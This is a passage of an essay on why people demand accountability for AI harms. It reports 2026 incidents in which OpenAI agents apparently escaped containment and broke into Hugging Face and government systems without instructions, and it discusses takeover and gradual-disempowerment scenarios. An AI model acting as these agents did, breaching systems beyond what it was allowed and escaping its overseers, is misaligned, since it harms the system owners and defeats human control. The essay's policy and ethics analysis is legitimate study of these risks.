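On 23 September the New York Times reported at least four further incidents. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without instructions to do so. Two days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had behaved unexpectedly on several American government sites. The models had reached public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the models had compromised the commission's systems. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon,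 2026) also lists the Department of Education as a target.

The Australian case may be more serious. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Australia began a forensic investigation after an agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. YAC News is little known and the headline is dramatic, so the account needs confirmation. If it is correct, the Australian government was unusually well placed to demand accountability, because a government can investigate a break-in itself without depending on the company to explain what happened.

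### What people demanded

The first proposals for new laws appeared two days after OpenAI's July announcement. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. Both had bipartisan support. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) presents the kill switch bill as a response to the hacks. But two days is little time to write a bill, so lawmakers may have had drafts ready and seen a good moment to introduce them.

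Many of the other demands were for an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted more details about how the hack happened. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned OpenAI on 31 July about how it secured and monitored its tests. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter in which Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He set a deadline of 24 September, the day before OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on government sites.

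Officials directed their criticism at OpenAI, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily when it had skipped its tests. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) issued on 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar objected that OpenAI had let the tests continue after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. Iowa later added a count about the testing of autonomous agents to its lawsuit against OpenAI.

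These reactions also bear on whether punishing the machine satisfies people. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The company later paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The House committee and the states sent their letters after the deactivation, so deactivating the model did not end the demands on the company. Doing so may have softened them, but nobody can know what officials would have written if the model had stayed in use.

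OpenAI also arranged an outside inquiry by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Nolan's article on the wiki, OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had a few days in its offices, and their remit covered roughly the week of the break-in. The AI researcher David Krueger pointed out that such groups have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because they depend on them for continued access. The inquiry gave the public more explanation than it would otherwise have had, but OpenAI was not held to account in the usual sense, because it chose the investigators and limited their questions.

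### Three readings of the same event

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, records three interpretations of the Hugging Face incident from people who agreed about what had happened. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called it a warning shot and said that developers should stop making models smarter. Others saw it as part of the trial and error of improving cybersecurity, and no reason to panic. Sceptics suspected that the disclosure helped OpenAI, because a frightening model is also impressive and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

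Each interpretation implies a different view of who is responsible and what they should do. If the break-in was trial and error, OpenAI should fix its tests and carry on. If it was publicity, the company deserves criticism for exaggerating and for acting surprised by what happened after it switched off safeguards. If it was a warning shot, restraint is needed, but it is less clear who should be restrained, because the phrase draws attention to a coming danger and away from whoever caused the break-in.

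In August, OpenAI adopted the phrase, calling the incident a "warning shot" for the company and "for the world". This description is reasonable, since other companies' models will soon have similar abilities, and Anthropic and Meta had already reported break-ins by theirs. But it also presents one company's failure as a problem for the whole industry. In Stone's terms, it replaces a story about carelessness with one about a complex system, in which it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

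### Polls before and after July

Americans were worried about AI in September 2026. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that month. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans in a CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

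Politico asked more than 2,000 adults that month about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds rated the chance "moderate" or higher, and 17% were "almost certain" it could happen. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about this risk as a marketing stunt.

Americans were already worried about AI before the escapes, so the escapes alone don't explain these fears. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) measured opinion on the speed of AI development before July, and AP-NORC measured it afterwards.

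| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | May 2026 | 71% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, in Associated Press | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Concern probably did not fall by September, although one way of comparing the Pew and AP-NORC polls suggests it did. The published figures show no change, but AP-NORC's answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who were unsure. If Pew's unsure respondents are left out, the share saying "too quickly" rises from 63% to 75%, and concern appears to have fallen. However, the pollsters used different wording and samples, which can easily move a result by several points.

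Support for a pause is just as hard to compare. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. The safety condition makes the earlier proposal easier to accept, so the lower figure does not mean that the escapes made people less worried.

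Opinion was also shifting against AI before the escapes. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). By September, an Anthropic researcher had also resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. News of either could have affected the answers that CBS and Politico received.

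Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from 1,330 adults in February and March and from 1,320 in a survey that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. Asking those questions again would allow a better comparison by showing whether opinion shifted afterwards, though it could not separate the effect of the escapes from that of other news that summer.

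### Worry, blame and priority

The September polls measured worry about AI, not blame for any particular escape. The demands for accountability described above came mostly from legislators, state officials and people who work on AI. There is much less evidence of what the rest of the public wanted from OpenAI.

The AP-NORC result does not show political priority either, because respondents rated each goal separately and could call control and jobs equally important. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator* but said he could do nothing about where AI was heading. Theusch may be as worried about machines as any researcher, but it is hard to see what he would demand or from whom.

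Jobs were already a leading concern before the escapes. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had reported a similar figure, seven in ten, in March.

The November midterm elections roughly showed which worries candidates thought would win votes. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Children harmed by chatbots are very easy to recognise as victims. A higher electricity bill doesn't fit the usual picture of a wrong well, since nobody raises it out of malice and the household is hardly a tragic victim. But the household knows exactly what it has lost, and it can complain to a utility or vote against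 a local data centre. Self-interest may explain the concern over bills better than moral psychology does.

The elections do not show whether voters cared about loss of control. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI in general did not seem to decide votes, outside some local races and ballot measures. It reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. But these groups can support a candidate with advertisements about any subject, so their results do not show what voters thought of the escapes.

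Representative Pat Ryan had promised hearings on OpenAI's conduct if the Democrats won the House. Although the election was mainly about other issues, they won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. OpenAI may therefore have to answer questions about a German wiki.

### A demand without a victim

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

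The damage does not seem to explain why the signers targeted Anthropic, because OpenAI's models had broken into more systems. OpenAI had also kept one of the incidents quiet. The signers mainly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, and that accusation can be made without a victim, as long as a company seems to be acting against its stated beliefs. Anthropic had described the danger in public, so its critics did not have to infer what it knew, as they would with most companies. The signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. People who disagree about how dangerous self-improving AI is can still agree that a company should not race to build something it calls dangerous.

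## The argument that loss-of-control risk will be neglected

The people who signed the November statement against Anthropic did not need a victim to prompt them, but many of them work on AI or write about it. The wider public may never push as hard for protection against loss of control as for protection against chatbots that harm children. One can turn this worry into a four-step argument.

1. People demand accountability for a harm when they can see a victim, a culprit and a resemblance to familiar wrongs.
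2. Loss-of-control risk has none of these until a late stage.
3. Companies and governments take few precautions against a risk when few people demand them.
4. They will therefore take precautions against loss of control too late.

Step 1 is false as a strict rule, because the Anthropic statement is a counterexample. A more plausible claim is that demands are much weaker when these three features are missing. Even for this weaker claim, the evidence that people respond to an apparent culprit is much better than the evidence that they respond to an identified victim. The main experiments on identified victims have failed to replicate.

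### The climate parallel

Psychologists have been making a similar argument about climate change for twenty years. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, Gilbert (2006) argued that people weren't panicking about global warming because it lacks four features that the human brain evolved to respond to and that terrorism has. Terrorism is meant to hurt people, offends their moral feelings, threatens them now rather than in fifty years, and changes things abruptly enough for everyone to notice. To illustrate the importance of intention, Gilbert compared anthrax, which killed almost nobody, with influenza, which killed at least 250,000 people a year and caused less worry.

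Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff's *Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (2012) gives a longer list of reasons why people may not see climate change as a moral problem. Climate change is abstract and complicated, nobody intends it, and its worst effects fall on people who live far away or have not been born. Uncertainty about the effects lets people hope for the best. People who feel accused of causing the problem look for reasons to deny it, and campaigners often appeal to values that only one political side emphasises. Most of these reasons also apply to loss of control. Guilt probably applies less, because people who use chatbots for everyday tasks are unlikely to feel accused of causing the risk.

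These explanations assume that people are not very concerned about climate change, but later evidence casts doubt on that. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed research on the idea that people fail to act because climate change seems remote. In opinion polls, most people said it was already happening and close to home. Those who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer did not reliably lead people to do more. In a study of 63 countries, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, belief in climate change averaged 86% and support for policies to address it averaged 72%.

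Supporting a policy in a survey is much weaker than demanding accountability for the damage, but people also seem willing to say who owes what. *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands* found strong support for the view that rich, high-emitting countries should help poor ones, even though no country set out to warm the planet.

So climate change is a poor precedent for step 1. Governments have acted slowly despite widespread support for action. The expense and the difficulty of getting every large emitter to act together may explain the delay better than a failure to recognise a wrong. AI policy faces both obstacles too, so precautions could still come late, though not for the reason the argument gives.

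### How people judge extinction

The worst result of losing control of AI systems would be human extinction. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who imagined the thousand torturers, also proposed finding out what people think is bad about extinction by having them compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between the first two. He saw a bigger difference between the last two, because survivors could rebuild civilisation, while extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

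In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked more than 2,000 people this question, with near-extinction defined as 80% of people dying. Most participants ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The table shows how many of these participants agreed with Parfit that the bigger difference was between 80% and 100% dying.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
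|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity will have a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the death and suffering of those alive at the time and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. This fits step 2, since people who would never be born are about as far from identified victims as anyone could be.

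The infertility version, however, removed all the deaths, and about twice as many British participants then saw extinction as uniquely bad. The increase among Americans was smaller and not quite significant. People may notice the permanent loss more easily when a catastrophe kills nobody. But participants knew from the question that humanity would end, and in a real loss of control people might not be told.

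A belief that extinction is almost impossible does not seem to explain why people neglect it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Asked about extinction alone, 63% of the Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

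The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. In one experiment, some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered their threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how they weighed extinction against other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. The lesson did not change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

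Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their results give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring current issues) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), untreated participants averaged about +0.5 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second, two months later. Those in the first had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, so the wording or order of the questions may have affected answers more than the lessons did.

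Neither set of studies measured demands for accountability. The questions about extinction did not mention a company that took a risk or an official who ignored a warning, so participants had nobody to accuse. At most, the results show that people think preventing extinction is important but give several other goals higher priority.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Step 2 is much less convincing for a sudden takeover by AI systems than for a slow loss of control, because people already know a villain for the sudden version from fiction. Anyone who has watched the computer HAL 9000 refuse to let an astronaut back into his ship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* can picture a machine deliberately turning on people. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the technology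 itself. One warned that a danger that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one.

A takeover like HAL's has most of Gilbert's four features. It is abrupt, seems intentional, and involves deceit or violence, but the threat lies in the future. A warning that sounds like a film may be easier to picture but harder to believe. Making the machine the villain can also distract from the people who built it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, suggests that humanlike descriptions may make speculative dangers vivid but says their effect needs more research.

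*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with no such villain. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey orders. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and use machines for policing. It would then have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. The paper compares this to states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

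Gradual loss of control could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps human officials in charge may fall behind its rivals. Meanwhile, people could get richer, crime could fall and elections could continue on schedule. Politicians would still sign the laws, but AI systems might write them and explain what they meant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event. In these respects it resembles the last version of Jamieson's story about Jack and Jill, in which many strangers unknowingly deprive future people of bicycles.

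People are also bad at noticing gradual change. Gilbert's example was a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch so slowly that nobody hears the difference. The experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) give some support to this. Some participants saw a town's temperatures over the years, while others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two sets of data had matched trends, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research. Participants who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher, apparently because the yes-or-no data created an illusion of a sudden shift.

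A similar presentation might help people notice gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A list of ministries that could still operate for a week without AI might make a stronger impression, though nobody has tested this.

Parts of the process could cause harms that people recognise much sooner. Someone who loses a job to an AI system knows what they have lost and can name the employer, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses in 2026. But meeting the resulting demands might not stop the public from losing its influence. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would help people who had lost their wages. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

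*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Some AI safety researchers also think the problem would largely disappear if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, since people could then use them to protect their own interests.

### Precaution without outrage

Step 3 conflicts with several cases in which people took precautions without much outrage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978. In 1987, shortly before scientists firmly established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases worldwide. Governments took these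 steps even though nobody could identify a particular person who had got skin cancer because of the gases.

People were still worried, and many Americans had stopped buying the sprays before the ban. Their worry was enough, even without a victim or a villain. A small number of companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes, which also helped. Similarly, only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, but they have no comparable substitute to sell.

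Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to decide who was at fault. This approach has had excellent results, but an industry can learn this way only if it survives its accidents. Aviation also needed deaths to prompt reform. The United States created its federal aviation agency in 1958 after a series of crashes, including a collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people.

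Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because regulators required strong containment buildings around commercial reactors before any had a serious accident. Researchers have found no clear health effects from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but within a year the American industry had set up a body to inspect its own plants. The owners knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against them all. People already dreaded radiation, and in 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that dread and unfamiliarity did much to explain why they considered nuclear power so risky. Their fear also did harm, since countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity.

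These cases show that outrage is not necessary if experts have enough authority, companies have a financial reason to be careful, or people are afraid enough. It is less clear how far any of these conditions applies to AI. Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of it. An airline loses passengers after a crash, whereas an AI company that reports an alarming ability may attract investors.

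Officials have nevertheless acted on the risk without waiting for a victim. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. California passed its law on reporting critical safety incidents ten months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Step 3 is therefore too strong, though public demands may still matter when a precaution is expensive and a powerful industry opposes it.

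### Whether the risks compete for attention

Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is causing now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how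 much they would matter.

Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

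*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also judged the distraction claim largely unsupported, noting that attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had in some cases grown. But people who read five headlines in an experiment do not have to divide a budget or choose the subject of a parliamentary hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments do not show whether such stories affect funding, expertise and regulation, where attention to one problem can more easily leave less for another.

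Anyone who worries that loss of control will be neglected might expect present harms to draw attention away from future ones. Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but expected both to matter about equally if they happened. This suggests a simpler explanation for weak demands about loss of control: many people doubted it would happen. The experiments took place in 2024, and the escapes of 2026 may have persuaded some of those who doubted it.

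### When demands come too late

Step 4 holds only if demands for accountability come after precautions have stopped being useful. The 2026 escapes are evidence against this in the case of a sudden takeover, because officials began to demand explanations and propose laws while the companies could still shut their models down. Other systems may fail without such a warning, but the assumption in step 2 that a culprit appears only at the end was wrong.

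Timing is a more serious problem for gradual disempowerment, because it could weaken people's power to complain effectively, which the victims of most harms keep. Citizens can hold a government to account because it needs their votes, taxes and work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to give citizens less influence. By the time people agreed that something had gone wrong, officials might be able to ignore them. AI systems could also help the authorities predict protests and stop them before they began.

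In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the researcher Wei Dai (2025) adds that solving the obvious safety problems could leave less time for the others. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until someone has solved the problem. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may let the release go ahead without a solution.

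Suppose a company will not release a model until it stops helping people make biological weapons, a problem that will take three years to fix. The model also has an obscure flaw that would take eight years to fix, but the company's leaders do not understand it and will not wait. If more researchers work on the weapons problem and solve it in two years, the company will release the model a year earlier, with the obscure flaw still in it. If someone instead makes the leaders understand the flaw, they will wait the full eight years. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, those that leaders easily understand, may have little or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

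This argument is about what leaders understand, and they may understand loss of control well even if most of the public sees no wrong in it. But a similar effect could occur with public demands. If companies stopped their chatbots from harming children, they would deserve credit, but they might also face less pressure over dangers that haven't left any parents grieving.

One objection is that solving obscure problems often depends on solving obvious ones first. Wei Dai attributes a version of this to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which researchers may need practice making present systems behave well before they can learn to supervise systems more capable than people. A commenter on the post added that problems become easier to solve as they become easier to see, because researchers can reproduce them and test solutions. If so, researchers who avoided a problem once everyone could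 see it would be giving up just when the work had become most productive. Another commenter suggested that many obscure problems are obscure because they are not very important. That is sometimes true, but hard to check when few people have examined the problem.

Several commenters doubted that even a problem leaders understood would make them wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence about loss of control, because offensive posts are a different kind of failure and officials had probably been negotiating the contract for some time. But OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the July escape, so a visible problem can cause at least some delay.

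Wei Dai responded by restricting the argument to problems that would delay a release. The logic then holds, but if few problems delay a release, solving problems does little to speed it up, and explaining the obscure ones may do little to slow it down.

Competition is the most likely reason for a company to go ahead anyway. Another commenter expected companies to release a system even if someone showed their leaders that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Suppose the leaders believe this figure but expect a rival to release an equally dangerous system a month later. Waiting would lose them customers and delay the danger by only a month. They would need to know that the rival would wait too, and neither a clearer explanation of the danger nor public anger at one company can assure them of that.

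## Answering for a risk before anyone is hurt

A law that bound every AI company could give each some assurance that its rivals would wait too. But it would have to restrain companies before anything had gone wrong, and whether that is fair depends on what people owe to those they endanger but do not harm. The public might even be right to react weakly to a danger spread over millions of people, if such a danger matters less than one that threatens a single person.

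### One certain death or a million small risks

After a mine collapsed in Chile in August 2010, the government spent between ten and twenty million dollars rescuing the 33 miners trapped underground. It had not taken cheaper safety measures that would have protected miners. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects work from several disciplines on this preference for helping people already known to be in danger. Philosophers disagree about whether the preference is a bias that governments should correct or a priority they can defend.

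Suppose a health ministry can either save Omar, who will otherwise certainly die, or protect a million other people who each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. Both options save one life on average. But if the ministry saves Omar, the outcome for the others could be very different depending on how their risk arises.

| Source of the risk | Nobody else dies | One person dies | More than one dies |
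|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that affects each person independently | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| One poisoned pill, which one of the million will take | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A virus that will either kill all million or never spread | 99.9999% | 0% | 0.0001% |

Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to favor either Omar or the million in any of these cases. Many philosophers object to adding up losses this way. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right only if one could justify it to each person individually. On this view, preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches, because no one person suffers all the headaches.

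Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Johann Frick judges a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Omar can complain that he will lose his life, while each of the others can complain only of a risk a millionth as serious, so the ministry should save Omar in all three cases.

The rival view judges a risk *ex post*, by the losses of those who turn out to be harmed. In the pill case somebody else will die, and that person's complaint will be as strong as Omar's, so neither option is better. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, prefers a version of this view in which the likelihood of such losses also matters. That version would presumably favour Omar in the virus case, because everyone else will almost certainly survive.

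Frick's case for judging by prospects is most persuasive when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit. Imagine a million children who will die of a virus unless vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine is the better bet for every child, and one could say so even to the parents of the roughly one thousand who died. Judging only by the worst eventual loss would mean choosing the first.

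An AI company could use this argument if its product improved everybody's prospects. In the country of 50 million, where a new model adds one chance in a hundred million to each inhabitant's risk of serious injury, better medical advice from the same model might easily outweigh the added risk. But the company would have to show that each inhabitant gained overall, and its own profits would not help the argument.

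Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose cracking glass will slightly but permanently disfigure the hostages. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should spare her.

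If the boxes are instead opaque, anyone could be in the ordinary one. On a well-being scale where full health is 10, disfigurement is 9.5 and death is 0, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view now implies that you should let the person in the ordinary box die, although the only change is that you cannot see who it is.

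This is a particular problem when judging companies, because a company often decides how much to find out about whom its product will hurt. If not knowing who the victims would be weakened their complaints, a company could benefit from not finding out. Frick might reply that he excuses ignorance only when removing it would be too burdensome. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under.

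Judging by prospects also gives strange results when the numbers are unequal. Frick would rescue one trapped miner rather than cut 100 colleagues' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, even though cutting the risk would save two lives on average. With a thousand colleagues, it would save twenty, and Frick concedes that here his view goes too far and must be combined with other moral principles. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of New York's eight million people. Without those other principles, Frick's view implies that we should save one Californian from certain death rather than stop the lottery, because each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand.

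Catastrophic loss of control resembles the virus more than the pill, because it might kill a great many people at once or never happen. In Francis's example of such a risk, 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die. Protecting New York would save 800 lives on average, but the most popular versions of both views favour saving the Texans.

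Francis would protect New York. On this proposal, a low probability of death weakens a person's claim but does not make it as trivial as a claim about a headache. Enough small risks of death can therefore outweigh one person's certain death. This seems right for the New Yorkers, though it is harder to apply when experts' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a thousand.

A newer defence of favouring identified people depends on whether the potential victim exists. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines having to either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because you certainly owe the person facing the revolver a justification, while there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. But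 the 50 million inhabitants do exist, so this defence arguably gives no reason to take them less seriously than Marta, the woman whose chatbot tells her not to take her epilepsy tablets. It gives a stronger reason to favour identified people over those whom a gradual loss of control might affect in a century.

Marta's complaint is 50 million times as strong as any inhabitant's if we judge by prospects. The two cases are much closer if we judge by outcomes, since there is a 50% chance that Marta is injured and about a 39% chance that at least one person in the country is. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about which comparison matters more. But their examples involve having to choose whom to save, while the public can usually demand explanations from both companies, so even if Marta should come first, that would not justify ignoring everyone else.

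### Whether a near miss wrongs anyone

Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices. Most people would say Beth did something wrong, but it is less clear that she did anything to Adam.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that exposing people to an unwanted risk harms them even if nothing comes of it, because they have a legitimate interest in avoiding such risks. John Oberdiek reached a similar conclusion from the value of autonomy, which requires that people have enough acceptable options for planning their own lives. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, whether or not he ever wants to. Oberdiek thinks other risks can remove safe options in the same way.

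One objection is that a risk that never causes harm leaves people's situation unchanged. Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, published a review of Oberdiek's work that gives the example of someone aiming a revolver with one bullet in it at a person eating dinner. The gun does not go off, and the diner, who never knew about it, has the same options as before. A reply on the site compares a gun that will kill you if you sit still with a device that will kill you if you move. The device removes far more options, but if you plan to stay in your chair, the gun is the more serious threat.

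In Rowe's own objection, a machine draws lottery balls and shoots Adam if number 13 comes up. A guardian who could predict perfectly that 13 would not come up would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, answers a similar argument by arguing that someone can know all the relevant facts before a decision without knowing how it will turn out. A guardian who knew only those facts would pay to stop the machine.

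Bowen doubts that risks are harms, except perhaps in a few cases. He imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. If the housemate hears about it and moves out in fear, the fear and the move are harms, but they come from learning about the risk, not from the risk itself. Bowen and Rowe both still think conduct like this matters morally.

Most plausibly, Beth wrongs Adam without harming him, much as an employer can wrong an applicant who has already found a better job. She gambles with his life for her own convenience whether or not she hits him. But sober drivers endanger pedestrians too. Fried (2015) warns in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that if philosophers applied their stricter principles to everyday risky conduct, they "would rule out all action". A defensible rule has to consider what precautions people took, what the activity is for, and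 whether those who bear the risk also share in the benefits. An AI company that skips its safety tests does badly on precautions, however useful its product is.

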